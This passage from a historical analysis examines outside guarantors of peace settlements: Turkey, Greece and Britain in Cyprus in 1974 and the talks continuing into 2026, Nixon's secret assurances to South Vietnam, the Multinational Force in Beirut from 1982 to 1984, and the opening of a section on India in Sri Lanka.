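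Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, asked to use Britain's bases for a joint operation. James Callaghan, the British foreign secretary, refused. He later said that the island needed fewer Greek troops rather than more Turkish ones, and Britain had already asked Greece to withdraw its officers. According to Nicolet, the consultations failed because the Greek colonels, who still thought a Turkish invasion unlikely, rejected British demands. He does not blame Callaghan's refusal. Turkey had threatened to invade in 1964 and 1967 but had not done so, which probably made its guarantee less believable in 1974.

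Turkish troops landed on 20 July. Ecevit called the landing a legal duty and "an act to put an end to invasion". He declined to tell reporters whether he would restore Makarios, or withdraw once his forces controlled the island. The parties agreed a ceasefire on 22 July. Sampson resigned the next day, and the Greek military government collapsed.

Clerides became acting president. According to *The Stance of the Three Guarantor Countries* (Theophanous, 2025), he immediately offered to reinstate the 1960 constitution. The Turkish side replied that it was too late. On 30 July the three guarantors, meeting in Geneva, accepted in principle that two autonomous administrations existed on the island. A second round of talks there failed, and on 14 August Turkey attacked again. When the fighting stopped two days later, Turkey held more than a third of Cyprus.

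Greece did not send an army, but Britain came closer to using force. After Turkish troops broke the ceasefire in late July, Callaghan sent reinforcements to the UN force, announced that he was sending fighter aircraft, and hinted strongly that British soldiers might fire on Turkish ones. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, told President Gerald Ford that threatening Turkey with military action was one of the stupidest things he had heard. Callaghan then told Clerides that Britain was no longer a superpower and could act only with the UN or the United States.

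In Theophanous's view, Washington mainly wanted to prevent a war between Greece and Turkey. In 1964 that had required stopping a Turkish landing. Once it was clear in 1974 that Greece would not fight, the United States could avoid the war without stopping Turkey. The ten-year restraint on Turkey had depended on American interests in NATO, which the treaty gave the Cypriots no way to influence. Theophanous also argues that Turkey had planned an invasion since the 1960s and merely used the coup as its opportunity. Turkey may well have planned for years, but the Greek government still gave it the breach it needed to invoke the treaty.

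### Did Article IV allow force?

Turkey has always maintained that the right to act alone includes the use of force. İnönü wrote of a "military operation" under Article IV in 1964, and Turkish governments repeated the claim ten years later. On this view, the phrase about acting alone would mean little if it covered only diplomatic protests, which states can make without a treaty. İnönü also cited a February 1959 agreement between the Greek and Turkish foreign ministers as evidence that both had understood the guarantee this way.

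Kareklas answers that Article IV does not expressly mention military force. He cites other treaties that were more explicit, such as the 1954 agreement in which Egypt gave Britain the right to re-enter the Suez Canal area with military forces after certain kinds of attack. The comparison supports his case but does not settle the question. "Action" is broad enough to cover force, and the guarantors may have left the word vague because they disagreed.

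A second dispute is whether a treaty right to intervene is compatible with the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against one another's territorial integrity or political independence except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Kareklas sets out the arguments on both sides. Defenders of the right argue that a sovereign state can limit its own sovereignty and that treaties bind those who sign them. They say Cyprus consented in advance, so a guarantor that uses the right does it no wrong. Many older jurists took this view, and the British lawyer Ian Brownlie still accepted it in 1963, well after the Charter came into force.

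Opponents reply that some rules are so basic that states cannot contract out of them. Under the Vienna Convention of 1969, a treaty is void if it conflicted with such a rule, called a peremptory norm, when the parties made it. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the convention, gave the Charter's ban on force as a conspicuous example. If they are right, Article IV either never authorised an invasion or was void to the extent that it did. A court would probably prefer to read "action" as lawful action, because that would save the rest of the treaty.

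Much therefore depends on how far consent given in 1960 can justify force against a government that opposes it in 1974. A government's request for troops during a crisis is easier to accept as consent than a general clause it signed fourteen years earlier. Makarios's complaint that others had settled the terms before he arrived further weakens the argument from consent, though his signature still counts.

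The third issue is whether Turkey acted with the treaty's "sole aim". The case is stronger for the July landing, since it followed an armed overthrow of the government and Turkey had at least asked Britain to act with it. But Ecevit refused to say whether he would restore Makarios, which casts doubt on the aim of even that landing. Restoring Makarios would not have fulfilled the treaty's aim by itself, because the power-sharing order guaranteed in 1960 had not operated for ten years.

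The August offensive is much harder to defend. By then Sampson and the Greek military government had gone, and Clerides had offered to return to the 1960 constitution. Turkish Cypriots could reasonably distrust that offer, since the constitution had failed to protect them in 1963 and nobody had enforced it. The Turkish government also said it was protecting Turkish Cypriot lives and property throughout the island. These are reasons for wanting a different settlement, but Article IV, even if it permitted force, allowed action only to restore the old one. The offensive instead divided the island, although Cyprus and the guarantors had promised to prevent partition.

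The Security Council never settled what Article IV allows. In July 1974 it called for the withdrawal of foreign troops not covered by the agreements and told the guarantors to negotiate. In August it formally disapproved of unilateral actions against Cyprus. Theophanous notes that none of the resolutions named Turkey as responsible.

Writers also disagree about Britain. Theophanous says it failed to meet its obligations, and Michael argues it broke the treaty. Riza lists Greece, Turkey and both Cypriot communities as violators, but not Britain. Britain's inaction in 1974 is hard to call a breach of Article IV, which imposed no duty to act. Its private support for enosis in 1964 is much harder to reconcile with Article II.

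### The guarantee in the present talks

Greek Cypriots rejected a UN plan to reunite the island in 2004, while Turkish Cypriots approved it. The next major attempt, in which the guarantors took part, collapsed at Crans-Montana, Switzerland, in July 2017. A dispute over Turkey's future role was one cause of past failures, according to *Turkey welcomes UN efforts to open crossings between the two parts of Cyprus* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Greek Cypriots opposed any direct Turkish intervention, and Turkish Cypriots considered Turkey's role necessary. Turkey blamed the Greek Cypriots for the collapse at Crans-Montana. After 2017 it stopped supporting a federation and demanded two states.

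The two sides still disagree about the guarantee. In November 2026 the Greek Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, called for a united country without "occupying armies or anachronistic guarantees" (Cyprus Mail, *Christodoulides on UDI day*, 2026). The Turkish Cypriot foreign minister, Tahsin Ertuğruloğlu, had said in July that neither his government nor Turkey would accept any arrangement that required them to give up Turkey's guarantor rights (Hürriyet Daily News, *Turkish Cyprus vows to preserve Türkiye's guarantor role*, 2026).

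Turkish commentators often point to Crete, which the great powers made autonomous under Ottoman sovereignty in 1898 and Greece annexed in 1913. Adasoy (2026), in *Cyprus shouldn't become Crete*, argues that Turkey's guarantee must remain in place to protect Turkish Cypriots from a repeat of that history. Riza points out that Greek Cypriots no longer seek union with Greece, which makes the analogy weaker than it was in 1960. But Turkish Cypriots could lose their share of government without such a union, as they did in 1963. Greek Cypriots have an equally concrete reason to fear the guarantee, because when Turkey last used it, it left troops on more than a third of the island.

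Diplomacy picked up after Tufan Erhürman, widely seen as less hardline than his predecessor, won the Turkish Cypriot leadership in 2025. Daily Sabah's *UN chief secures expanded talks prospect on future of divided Cyprus* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, met both leaders in Nicosia in July 2026 and said that they and the guarantors had agreed in principle to a wider meeting. Christodoulides wants negotiations to resume where they stopped at Crans-Montana. Kanlı's *More councils, without an agreed basis for a Cyprus solution* describes a Greek Cypriot media report that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had told Guterres that Turkey would attend but still insisted on two states. The UN confirmed that the two men had discussed Cyprus but did not publish those details.

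On 9 November the leaders agreed to open two more crossings along the 180-kilometre ceasefire line, which the UN force still patrols. At the end of the month there was still no agreement on the meeting with the guarantors, according to Yeni Şafak's *No common ground for comprehensive negotiations in Cyprus* (2026). Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December, invited both leaders to New York for 10 December, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief to host Cypriot leaders in New York* (2026) reported.

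## South Vietnam, 1973–1975: a secret promise the guarantor could not keep

South Vietnam's guarantee was a promise in private letters from President Richard Nixon, whereas the guarantors of Cyprus had a treaty they could cite and soldiers on the island. Nixon promised to respond with force if communist North Vietnam broke the Paris Accords, the January 1973 agreement that took American troops out of the Vietnam War. Within seven months, Congress passed a law barring him from keeping that promise. North Vietnam's army captured Saigon, the southern capital, in April 1975.

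### A ceasefire that left northern troops in the South

Four parties signed the accords on 27 January 1973: the United States, North Vietnam, South Vietnam under President Nguyen Van Thieu, and the Provisional Revolutionary Government, a rival communist-led government in the South. Under the text in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1977), a ceasefire was to begin that night, and the forces of the two southern parties were to stay in place. The United States had to end all military activity against the North, clear or disable the mines it had laid in northern ports, and withdraw its troops and military advisers from the South within sixty days. It also promised not to intervene in South Vietnam's internal affairs.

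No clause required North Vietnam to withdraw its troops from the South. The State Department's *Breakdown of Negotiations, November 1972–December 1972* gives an American estimate of between 140,000 and 300,000 troops there. Their presence was Thieu's main objection to the draft. North Vietnam denied having any troops in the South. Its negotiator, Le Duc Tho, told Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, that the soldiers were volunteers, or southerners and their children who had gone home to fight.

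The Americans tried to turn this denial to Thieu's advantage. They drafted a note arguing that if the North had no troops in the South, it was claiming no right to keep any there. Kissinger sent the note to Saigon in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, and Nixon's accompanying letter listed other clauses that would make a continued northern presence illegal. The arguments had some legal merit, but no northern soldiers left because of them.

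The accords also banned the southern parties from bringing in extra weapons, though they could replace worn-out ones. The Defense Department's official history *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* points out that nothing limited Soviet and Chinese military aid to North Vietnam. The agreement would thus shift power toward the North, since Saigon would lose the remaining American troops in two months while much of the North Vietnamese army stayed in place.

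An international commission of Canada, Indonesia, Hungary and Poland was supposed to watch the ceasefire, but it could issue a finding only if all four agreed. Hungary and Poland had communist governments, and either could block a finding against North Vietnam. Thieu complained that the commission was unbalanced. Nixon disagreed, but told him that it mattered far less than their own determination to make the agreement work.

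### A council that never came into being

The accords called for a National Council of National Reconciliation and Concord with three equal segments, usually understood as one for each southern party and one for neutrals. The Council would make decisions unanimously, encourage the parties to carry out the accords, and organise elections. It would have no ministries or soldiers.

Nixon assured Thieu in November 1972 that the Council was "in no way a governmental body". His letter, which is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vietnam*, describes an argument over the Vietnamese translation. The North wanted a term for the Council that suggested governing authority, and the Americans wanted one that suggested only administration.

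Even this limited body never came into being. Reuters' *FRANCE* (1973) reported that two months after the ceasefire, the two southern parties had again failed to agree on an agenda for political talks. Each went on governing the territory it held and fighting for more. The accords proposed a weak form of power-sharing, but the parties never shared government, so an outsider had no such arrangement to protect. The guarantees covered the ceasefire and the South's right to choose its own future. Vietnam is therefore a good test of a promise that others in the guarantor's own government can block, but not of power-sharing.

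### A public guarantee and a private one

The public guarantee was the Act of Paris, signed on 2 March 1973 by the four parties to the accords, the four members of the commission, and China, the Soviet Union, France and Britain. According to the *Text of Declaration by Paris Conference on Vietnam* (1973), the signatories approved the accords and promised to do nothing contrary to them. After a serious violation, the parties to the accords were to consult the other signatories about "necessary remedial measures", but no signatory had to take any.

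It was also hard to call the signatories together. The conference could meet again at the joint request of the United States and North Vietnam, or at the request of any six of the twelve signatories. Half of the signatories were communist governments, so if North Vietnam objected, Saigon would have needed the support of every other non-communist signatory or of at least one communist government. Unlike the Ottomans on Mount Lebanon, North Vietnam had no reason to fear that the signatories would send troops.

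Nixon privately made Thieu a stronger promise. On 14 November 1972 he gave his "absolute assurance" that if North Vietnam broke the agreement, he intended to take "swift and severe retaliatory action". On 5 January 1973 he wrote that "we will respond with full force" (Nixon, 1973, *Letter from Richard Nixon to Nguyen Van Thieu*). Between the two letters he ordered heavy bombing of the area around Hanoi, the northern capital. According to the summary accompanying *Text of Letter from President Nixon to President Thieu* (Nixon, 1972), he wanted to end the conflict quickly and show how he would respond to a violation.

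Nixon made these promises to only one of the parties, so in private he was acting as South Vietnam's patron. His letters offered the Provisional Revolutionary Government no protection if Thieu's army broke the ceasefire, and both sides did break it. The letters were also hard to reconcile with the American promise in the accords to stay out of South Vietnam's affairs. Nixon could have argued that a northern attack released him from that promise, but the accords gave him no explicit right to resume bombing.

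The letters combined promises with threats. On 20 January Nixon told Thieu to reply by noon the next day, Washington time. If Thieu refused to join the agreement, the Americans would initial it without him, and Congress would be much less likely to keep funding his government. Nixon added that he would then have to leave his planned assurances out of his speech announcing the agreement, because they would no longer look voluntary. Thieu gave way, which the history *Black April* attributes to repeated threats to cut off all American aid.

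Nixon also tried to give North Vietnam a reason to comply. On 1 February 1973 he told its prime minister that the United States would help rebuild the North "without any political conditions" (Nixon, 1973, *Letter from President Richard M. Nixon*). The letter mentioned a programme of about $3.25 billion over five years. Congress never provided the money, so North Vietnam had none of this aid to lose by going back to war.

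### A promise that needed Congress

A president could order bombing on his own authority, and American aircraft were still bombing Cambodia in the first half of 1973. But only Congress could fund a long campaign, and it could also ban one by law. Nixon's letters committed him and, at most, the officials who worked for him.

A possible violator must consider both whether the president would want to punish an attack and whether Congress would let him. Suppose North Vietnam thought Nixon was 80 percent likely to want to punish an attack and Congress 60 percent likely to let him. If the two are independent, the chance of punishment is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent, just below the even chance needed to deter Red in the earlier example. Once Congress forbids the use of force, the chance that it will let the president act drops to almost zero, and his resolve hardly matters.

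Keeping the letters private made the problem worse. Even Walter's weakest category of guarantee is a public promise. Members of Congress who had never seen Nixon's letters could vote against bombing without feeling that they were breaking a US promise. In his televised address of 23 January, quoted in papers at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Nixon promised to keep aiding South Vietnam within the terms of the agreement. He hinted at a news conference that March that he might use force, but he never asked Congress to approve a commitment to do so.

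In April 1975, as South Vietnam was collapsing, President Gerald Ford's staff gathered Nixon's letters and prepared a press statement. It claimed that the private exchanges did not differ in substance from what Nixon's government had said in public, and cited a joint communiqué, a news conference and a foreign policy report. The claim was partly right, since anyone who followed Nixon's public remarks knew that he might bomb again. But a hint at a news conference was easier to abandon than an "absolute assurance" to South Vietnam's president while he was deciding whether to sign the peace agreement.

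In the letter of 14 November, Nixon told Thieu that his own ability to react effectively depended on public support at home, and that Thieu must not appear to be the obstacle to peace. Later that month, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Thieu received a warning that the new Congress would not back Nixon's policy if Saigon seemed to be blocking a settlement. In January Nixon told Thieu that even Barry Goldwater and John Stennis, two of South Vietnam's oldest friends in the Senate, were threatening its aid. Nixon meant these warnings to make Thieu sign, but they also gave Thieu good reason to doubt that Congress would pay for another air war.

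### How the promise lost its force

Officials at first prepared to enforce the ceasefire. Early in 1973 a crisis committee under Kissinger told the Defense Department to plan military and diplomatic responses to violations during and after the sixty-day withdrawal, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Washington Special Actions Group Meeting*. Meanwhile, North Vietnam was sending men and equipment south. Nixon could still have bombed them, but that would have put the release of American prisoners at risk. He ordered no strikes on North Vietnam, even after the last prisoners came home at the end of March.

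By June both houses of Congress had voted to stop funding the bombing of Cambodia, and the Watergate scandal had forced several of Nixon's closest aides to resign. On 10 June, less than five months after the accords, Kissinger (1973), in another *Backchannel Message*, had an American diplomat tell South Vietnam's foreign minister that circumstances beyond Washington's immediate control had "limited our freedom of action". This was an admission that the promised response was not coming.

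Nixon vetoed one ban on bombing at the end of June, then accepted a compromise that let him continue until 15 August. After that date he could not spend money on combat in or over North Vietnam, South Vietnam, Laos or Cambodia unless Congress agreed. US Foreign Policy Perspective's *South Vietnam 1968-73* points out that Congress no longer had American troops or prisoners in Vietnam to worry about. The troops' withdrawal removed one of the main reasons for Congress to tolerate more bombing, although in Beirut a decade later losses among American troops would help to end a mission.

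In November 1973 Congress overrode Nixon's veto to pass the War Powers Resolution. It requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into combat and, in most cases, to end their involvement after sixty days unless Congress authorises it. The August ban already went further for Vietnam, but the vote showed that two-thirds of each house would defy Nixon over the use of force. He resigned in August 1974.

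Aid fell as well. According to minutes of a crisis meeting in January 1975, reposted by the blog bachvietnhan (2025) in *20251129 CDTL Biên Bản Cuộc Họp Của Của Thượng Hội Đồng Washington*, officials had programmed $1.4 billion in military aid for the year, but Congress authorised $1.0 billion and then appropriated only $700 million. Higher oil prices had also made fuel more expensive. Ford asked for another $300 million, which would have brought the total to the authorised amount. One defence official at the meeting called that figure "the absolute minimum".

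The loss of Phuoc Long, a province north of Saigon, prompted the meeting. The CIA's *The Situation in Indochina* (1975) reported that northern troops had captured the provincial capital on 6 January. Kissinger, by now secretary of state, wanted to frighten North Vietnam out of thinking it could take the South. The officials discussed sending an aircraft carrier into the Gulf of Tonkin, off the northern coast, and moving heavy bombers to Guam or Thailand. Some worried that moving bombers would inflame an election in Thailand, and that headlines about carriers would endanger the aid request. Kissinger also learned that the carrier he had thought was in the Gulf had stayed further south.

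These moves were signals, and no American attack followed the loss of the province. The officials agreed to draft a strong note to the signatories of the Act of Paris. When one official suggested reconvening the conference, Kissinger answered that "we don't have an ally among them" and said that not even France or Britain supported the American view. The public guarantee was therefore no use to Saigon two years after its signing.

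North Vietnam attacked in the Central Highlands in March 1975. Thieu ordered his troops to withdraw, and the withdrawal turned into a rout. On 25 March Ford wrote to him, praising his courage and expressing confidence that the South Vietnamese would succeed (letter reposted by bachvietnhan, 2024). In April the White House acknowledged, in its statement on Nixon's letters, that the 1973 law had ruled out a military reaction.

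By 1975, government lawyers were unsure whether troops could legally be used even for a rescue. When the White House asked what restrictions applied to using them to evacuate Americans and endangered foreigners, the Justice Department's *Use of Troops in Vietnam and Cambodia* (1975) named the War Powers Resolution as one of two possible obstacles. Ford asked Congress for emergency military aid but did not get it, and Saigon fell on 30 April.

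### Did Congress break a guarantee that could have worked?

At the January meeting, Kissinger said officials should tell Congress that its cuts had caused the deterioration and that it must take full responsibility for the American dead. In papers held at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the Ford administration argued that South Vietnam could defend itself with enough aid, that aid had been sufficient until Congress cut it in June 1974, and that the garrison's stand in Phuoc Long's capital proved the army would fight. The South had also held off a major northern offensive in 1972 with the help of American bombing.

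The August ban certainly removed any remaining chance of bombing, and North Vietnam knew about the ban. It is less clear whether the guarantee was working before then. William Le Gro, an American colonel who had served in Saigon, judges in *Vietnam*, a history hosted by NYMAS, that the northern leaders probably never seriously expected American reprisals after the raids of December 1972. He thinks the ban must have greatly reduced any fear they still had, and that the loss of Phuoc Long ended it. If he is right, Congress weakened a threat that North Vietnam already doubted. Nixon had also not punished North Vietnam while the law still allowed him to.

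A harsher explanation is that Nixon and Kissinger never expected to save South Vietnam and wanted only a "decent interval" between their withdrawal and its defeat, so that voters would not blame them. Kissinger used the phrase in a note for his first visit to Beijing in July 1971. In a taped conversation in August 1972, he told Nixon that they needed a formula to hold things together for a year or two, after which Vietnam would be a backwater. On this reading, the letters to Thieu were a way to get his signature.

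The tapes are strong evidence that Nixon and Kissinger thought South Vietnam might well fall and were prepared to live with that, but weaker evidence that neither would have done anything to prevent it. The contingency plans of early 1973 suggest that officials took enforcement seriously for a time, and Kissinger was still pressing for aid in 1975. A defender of the decent-interval theory can reply that the plans did not commit anyone to act, and that requesting aid Congress was likely to refuse would shift the blame to Congress. The records fit a mixture of motives better than a firm intention either to enforce the agreement or to abandon the South. Nixon may have meant to bomb if it was easy and popular, while accepting that the South might fall if it was not.

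South Vietnam might also have lost whatever the Americans did. The accords left a large hostile army inside the country, and North Vietnam's suppliers faced no limits. Thieu's badly managed retreat in March 1975 destroyed much of his own army. Kissinger wrote in a May 1975 memo, reposted by bachvietnhan (2025), that the United States had first trained the South Vietnamese for a conventional invasion when they faced a political struggle, and that after 1973 they had prepared for a political struggle but faced a conventional invasion.

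Jespersen's *Kissinger, Ford, and Congress* notes that when the northern leaders drew up their plans in 1974, they expected victory no earlier than 1976 and probably not until 1979. More aid or a few weeks of bombing might therefore have delayed the defeat by several years. But a delay would not have removed the northern troops, and Saigon would have needed a similar rescue during the next offensive from a later president and Congress, whom Nixon's letters could not commit.

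Thieu had reason to suspect much of this when he agreed to the accords. But Nixon was threatening to cut off aid immediately if he refused, so even a doubtful promise was the better choice.

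## Beirut, 1982–1984: a force that left after its losses

Ronald Reagan sent Marines to Beirut twice, both times as part of a Multinational Force with France and Italy. The first force arrived in August 1982, just after the United States had promised to guarantee the safety of Palestinian civilians, and left days before a militia massacred many of them. The second force came to support Lebanon's government. Two bombings on one morning in October 1983 killed 299 of its American and French members, and the Marines left four months later.

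### A contested state

Lebanon was still formally a power-sharing state in 1982. In 1920 France had added surrounding districts to Mount Lebanon, creating a larger country where only about 30 percent of the people were Maronites. According to the DOD Commission (1983), the Pentagon's inquiry into the October 1983 bombing, the unwritten National Pact of 1943 reserved the presidency for a Maronite, the post of prime minister for a Sunni and the speaker's chair for a Shiite, with six Christian deputies for every five non-Christians. The army's commander was always a Maronite.

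Under the pact, the Maronites agreed to stop inviting Western intervention and the Sunnis agreed to stop seeking union with Syria. The pact's makers did not look for an outside guarantor. The bargain broke down after the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) built an armed base in Lebanon for attacks on Israel. Most Muslims supported the PLO's presence and most Maronites opposed it. After the civil war of 1975–76, militias and the Syrian army held much of the country, and the government had little power.

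### The guarantee to Palestinian civilians

Israel invaded in June 1982 and besieged the PLO in Beirut. The American envoy Philip Habib negotiated the fighters' evacuation. The *Departure Plan* (1982), in Palquest's text, let each fighter take one personal weapon and required the PLO to hand the rest to the Lebanese army. It committed the American and Lebanese governments to provide "appropriate guarantees of safety" for the civilians left behind, including the fighters' families. The PLO gave up its means of protecting these people in return for an outsider's promise, which is the risk Walter describes.

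The American guarantee rested on assurances from Israel and from the leaders of certain Lebanese groups. The plan did not say what the United States would do if one of them broke its word. About 800 Americans would stay for at most thirty days and would not engage in combat. When a reporter asked whether they would leave immediately if someone shot at them, Reagan answered, "Yes. Yes." (Reagan Library, 1982).

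About 15,000 Palestinian and Syrian fighters left Beirut. The Multinational Force was scheduled to stay until 21–26 September to help the Lebanese army secure the area, but the whole force had left by 10 September. The plan allowed any contributing government to withdraw its troops early.

On 14 September an assassin killed Bashir Gemayel, the president-elect and leader of a Christian militia. Israeli troops then occupied West Beirut. From 16 to 18 September they let Christian militiamen into the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps, where the militiamen massacred Palestinian and Lebanese civilians. The DOD Commission counts the dead in the hundreds, while the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 080* (2024) says there were probably well over 1,000.

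If the force had kept to its schedule, it would have been in Beirut that week. Troops with orders not to fight might not have stopped the killing, but their presence might have made Israel more reluctant to enter West Beirut.

### The second force

The Marines returned on 29 September. French and Italian troops had landed three days earlier, and a British contingent joined later. According to *When Do Leaders Change Course?* (2019), a study of declassified American records, Reagan wanted the force to help get Israeli and Syrian troops out of Lebanon, strengthen the national army and restore the government's control. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the mission. Reagan told Congress that the mission excluded combat and that every armed group in the area had promised not to interfere.

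The force had grown to about 5,800 troops by October 1983, according to *From Peacemaking to 'Vigorous Self-Defense'* (Varady, 2015). That was well above Walter's threshold for a moderate guarantee, but the factions had not agreed on a new settlement for the troops to guarantee. The troops had come to help a government now led by Bashir's brother, Amin Gemayel. If Gemayel used the army against his rivals, the force had no agreed terms to hold him to. The United States was therefore closer to being his patron than a guarantor.

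### How a neutral force became a party

Most Lebanese welcomed the Marines at first. In November 1982 the Marines began training the Lebanese army. In April 1983 a bomb at the American embassy killed 17 Americans and more than 40 other people. In June the Marines started patrolling with the army.

On 17 May 1983 Lebanon and Israel signed an agreement for an Israeli withdrawal and special security measures in southern Lebanon. Israel would leave only if Syria and the PLO left at the same time, but neither had taken part in the negotiations, and Syria refused. In July the Druze leader Walid Jumblatt announced a Syrian-backed front against the agreement. By signing it, the government that the Marines were supporting had taken one side in Lebanon's main foreign-policy dispute.

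That summer the army fought the Shiite militia Amal in Beirut and Druze forces in the Shuf mountains above the city. The United States promised to deliver equipment to the army faster. Israeli troops left the Shuf on 4 September, and the next day Druze forces routed the main Christian militia there. The army moved into Suq al-Gharb, a town on high ground overlooking the airport where the Marines were based.

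American officials decided that the Marines would not be safe if the Lebanese army lost the town, so on 19 September US Navy destroyers fired in support of the soldiers defending it. The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Tuesday, September 20, 1983*, part of a daily chronology, reports that American officers visited the army's positions the next day to consult on targets. Protecting the high ground made military sense, since shells had already killed Marines at the airport. But American forces were now firing on Druze fighters for attacking the Lebanese army.

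The DOD Commission found that the militias had come to see the Marines as "pro-Israel, pro-Phalange [the Gemayels' party], and anti-Muslim". The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that the Muslim factions were right that the United States had taken the government's side, though leaders in Washington did not see this.

### The bombings and the Long Commission

At 6:22 a.m. on 23 October 1983, a suicide bomber drove a truck into the Marines' headquarters building at the airport and set off explosives equivalent to more than 12,000 pounds of TNT. The blast killed 241 Americans. Almost immediately afterward, another suicide bomber destroyed a French barracks, killing 58 people (*The Making of a Tragedy*, 2023). American intelligence linked the attack on the Marines to Iran and Syria.

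The Pentagon's inquiry, known as the Long Commission and chaired by Admiral Robert Long, reported in December. It criticised the local commanders for putting about 350 men in one building, relaxing alert procedures and telling some sentries not to load their weapons. It also held the chain of command responsible, up to the American headquarters in Europe. The Marines had received many warnings about car bombs, but few contained useful details. The commission concluded that a bomb this powerful would probably have caused heavy casualties even if it had gone off on the road about 330 feet away.

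The commission's criticism of the mission extended higher up the chain of command. The Marines' orders were to provide a "presence", which their commanders understood as being visible without appearing threatening. The commanders judged security measures partly by whether they would spoil that impression.

According to the commission, the force's safety had depended from the start on four conditions: Beirut would be fairly peaceful, the Lebanese army would protect the areas where the force operated, the mission would be short, and the force would leave if anyone attacked it. By the end of September 1983 the conditions behind the original orders no longer held, but the United States had expanded its military role anyway. The fourth condition was odd for a force meant to reassure others, because an enemy could make it leave by attacking. In practice, though, the Marines had stayed through weeks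 of shelling.

Officials who spoke to the commission disagreed about whether the naval gunfire at Suq al-Gharb led to the bombing. Some thought the attackers would have struck whatever the Marines did. Lebanese officials disagreed about the motive, according to a New York Times summary in COJS's *October 24, 1983 TNT terrorists attack Beirut International Airport*. Some believed the bombers wanted to wreck planned reconciliation talks in Geneva, while others thought they wanted to drive out the force.

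### From vows to stay to withdrawal

The day after the bombing, Reagan said the United States had "vital interests in Lebanon", as quoted in Hot Air's *When Reagan cut and run* (2014). Within days he allowed American forces to support Lebanese army positions outside Beirut. In December, 28 American aircraft attacked Syrian targets in Lebanon. Two were shot down, and one airman was killed and another captured.

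By 1 February 1984 House Democrats had agreed on a resolution calling for withdrawal. Two days later the Wall Street Journal published Reagan's reply to the House speaker, Tip O'Neill, which The American Spectator's *Anatomy of a Withdrawal* quotes: "He may be ready for surrender, but I'm not." In a radio address that week, Reagan said the difficulties were no reason to "cut and run".

The Lebanese army lost West Beirut to Muslim militias. A government report held by the Reagan Library (2025) says that some units suffered heavy losses through surrender, desertion or refusal to fight, although most of the army remained loyal. On 7 February Reagan announced that the Marines would move to ships offshore. The next day two American warships fired 790 rounds at artillery and rocket positions in Syrian-controlled territory. JTA's *State Dept. Says Reagan's Order to Move Marines out of Beirut* (1984)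 reports that the State Department insisted the Marines' move was a "redeployment", not a pullout.

Britain was also withdrawing its contingent. In a letter published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (1984), Reagan asked Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher to delay announcing that the British withdrawal was permanent. The last company of Marines left on 26 February. By 30 March, Reagan (1984) was telling Congress that the Marines were available to protect American military and diplomatic personnel. He did not offer the Lebanese government the same protection, though he still wanted to send it aid.

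Syria increased its pressure on Gemayel, and his government cancelled the May 1983 agreement in March 1984. He remained president until 1988, but he had to bring Jumblatt and the leader of Amal into the cabinet. The civil war continued, and Syria later became the guarantor of the settlement that ended it.

### Did the bombing drive the Marines out?

An opponent can make a guarantor leave without defeating it. In the earlier example, upholding the settlement was worth 4 to the guarantor and backing down would lose it 3 in credibility, so it would stay unless its losses exceeded 7. If the settlement were worth only 1, losses above 4 would make it leave. No Lebanese militia could defeat the US Navy, but a small group with a truck bomb could inflict heavy losses on the mission. Belgium likewise withdrew its peacekeepers from Rwanda in 1994 after Rwandan soldiers killed ten of them.

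Varady argues that Washington never considered Lebanon one of its main foreign-policy concerns. Secretary of State George Shultz and other supporters of the mission told Reagan that American credibility was at stake. But credibility is a different interest from Lebanon itself, and a government can try to protect it while leaving, for example by calling a withdrawal a redeployment.

Reagan expanded the military role after the bombing, as *When Do Leaders Change Course?* shows, so the historian Benny Morris is wrong about the timing when he writes that the deaths "instantly broke Washington's resolve". Public support for the mission rose at first, and when Reagan announced the redeployment, it was about where it had been in early October. Weinberger and the military chiefs had wanted to leave before the attack, which mainly hardened the positions Reagan's advisers already held. The study concludes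 that the collapse of the Lebanese army, which it considers unrelated to the bombing, forced Reagan to accept that the mission had failed.

The mission was in serious political trouble well before the bombing. Syria had refused to withdraw from Lebanon, and the Lebanese army was fighting the communities it needed to win over. That autumn a CIA analyst, Graham Fuller, warned that the United States had "reached the end of the road". Weinberger later wrote that the policy had depended on diplomatic success, and that without it no military action short of war could have worked.

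The bombing probably still affected how the mission ended. Robert Pugh, in a study hosted by the Nautilus Institute (2012), writes that the bombing roused Congress and the public, and that the administration was already planning an early withdrawal when the Lebanese army collapsed. Reagan confirmed in his *Statement on the Situation in Lebanon* (1984) that his government had been considering changes to the deployment before the latest fighting. Once the army lost West Beirut, staying would have required many more troops, and the October deaths must have made that harder to defend.

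Both causes can fit the same arithmetic. Suppose a settlement is worth 4, and the army's collapse cuts the chance of saving it to one in four. The expected gain from staying is then only 1, and the guarantor will accept losses of up to 4 instead of 7. It may therefore leave at a level of danger it had accepted a few months earlier.

Few people outside the White House could have known how much each cause contributed to the withdrawal, but anyone could see that the Marines had left four months after the bombing. Reagan had warned in his "cut and run" address, quoted by The Spectator (1984), that leaving would signal to terrorists everywhere that they could gain by attacking innocent people.

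## Sri Lanka, 1987–1990: a guarantor that became a combatant

In July 1987 India guaranteed an agreement meant to give Sri Lanka's Tamil minority a share of power, and sent troops to carry it out. Unlike the Americans in Beirut, the Indians stayed after they began to lose men. They spent more than two years fighting the Tamil Tigers, the strongest Tamil armed group, and lost nearly 1,200 soldiers. By the time the last Indian troops left in March 1990, both the Tigers and the Sri Lankan government wanted them gone.

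### A patron of the Tamils turns guarantor

Politicians from the Sinhalese majority dominated Sri Lanka's government. In 1983 mobs killed as many as 3,000 Tamils, and many young Tamils joined armed groups fighting for an independent state, Tamil Eelam, in the north and east. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, led by Velupillai Prabhakaran, became the most powerful of these groups.

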